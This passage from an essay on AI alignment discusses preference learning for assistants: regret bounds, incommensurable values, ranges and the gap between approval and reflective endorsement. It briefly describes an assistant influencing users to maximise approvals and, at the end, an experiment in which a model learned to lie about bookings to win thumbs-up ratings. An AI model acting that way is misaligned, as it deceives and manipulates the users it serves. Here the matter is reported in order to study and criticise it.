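So a learner that influences later reactions can still have low regret, but this no longer means that it is following the user's original values. Zou and colleagues measure regret against a seller who knows how every purchase changes demand and uses this to raise revenue. If an assistant earned a reward for each approval, the equivalent benchmark would be an assistant that influenced its user to get the most approvals. Low regret would then mean getting almost as many approvals as that benchmark. The guarantee also requires the learner to observe the state, and an assistant can't directly observe a user's trust or mood.

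### Values that do not fit on one scale

In a weighted sum, other concerns can outweigh any single concern. A user might never want the assistant to share medical records, however urgent the task. If the assistant measures how much medical information a step reveals, a small disclosure lowers the threshold only slightly, and enough urgency makes up for it.

A simple solution is to add a yes-or-no feature for medical records with a large negative weight. For more complicated rules, the assistant can use Liu and colleagues' method for general hypothesis classes, and its total loss still doesn't depend on T. Giving up linearity can mean more mistakes and much more computing, but the assistant can still learn the thresholds if it has the right features and a suitable set of possible rules.

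A deeper objection is that some values have no common scale. *The Specification Trap* (2025) bases this argument on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality are often *incommensurable*. In that case, no correct θ exists to be found, because "there is no right weighting to know".

Suppose a user can't decide between visiting an old friend and going to a family wedding. If the two trips were equally valuable to them, a 50-dollar discount on one should settle it. If they still can't decide, the trips may be incommensurable, or the user may be unsure. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that behaviour rarely reveals which. A binary search over discounts would still end at a dollar amount, whether the trips were equally valuable, the trips were incommensurable, or the user was unsure.

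John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single numerical scale can represent a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality. Defenders of preferences can cite this theorem, but one of its axioms is that the person can compare any two options, which the critics deny.

A more practical reply is that the assistant must make the trade-off somehow, because it has to book one trip or the other. This justifies choosing a level, but not treating that level as the user's own judgement. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) take a middle position, accepting learning a single scale for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other. Choosing between two flights is probably such a task, but choosing between a friend and a family wedding may not be.

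Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacing single numbers with ranges in the harder cases. Suppose the user always accepts steps up to 0.5, always refuses steps above 0.7, and has no settled view in between. The assistant can learn the two ends of this range and ask before any step inside it. The guarantees can't cover a more exact threshold because the user doesn't have one.

### Approval without endorsement

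Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences aren't basic. Suppose a user approves every time the assistant writes a polite message to an airline. They may care about courtesy or think that politeness gets refunds faster. Both reasons produce the same reactions until rudeness starts to get refunds faster.

Several recent works develop this criticism:

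- *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that current training methods treat preferences as static and the same for everyone.
- *Positive Alignment* (2026) points out that people may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding, even when this isn't good for them.
- *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI. A system that satisfies preferences may therefore have respected what people want, or changed it.
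- *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) claims that even consistent preferences often harm society. It proposes fixed requirements of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for different values within those limits.

The strongest reply is that ignoring approval would give too much power to whoever decides what people should want. Sharma and colleagues, who also criticise short-term approval, warn that an AI can disempower users by replacing their value judgements with its own, even with good intentions. Preferences have also been very useful for predicting behaviour, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that much of modern economics is based on them. An assistant could keep approval as evidence but ask for it later, once the user has seen the results and had time to think. This would help with regrets and passing wishes, but not with false beliefs that the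 user never questions.

The regret bounds don't depend on whether approval expresses a value. If the other premises hold, the assistant will still learn to predict what the user accepts. But the bounds can't show that users would endorse their yes or no reactions on reflection, so low regret is weaker evidence when the stakes are high or the user is vulnerable.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects that such standards can also be incommensurable. An assistant might have to choose between being honest and being kind, with no common scale for comparing them. But many cases are easier. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to lie about bookings, which a standard against such lies would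 forbid no matter how many simulated users gave it a thumbs-up.
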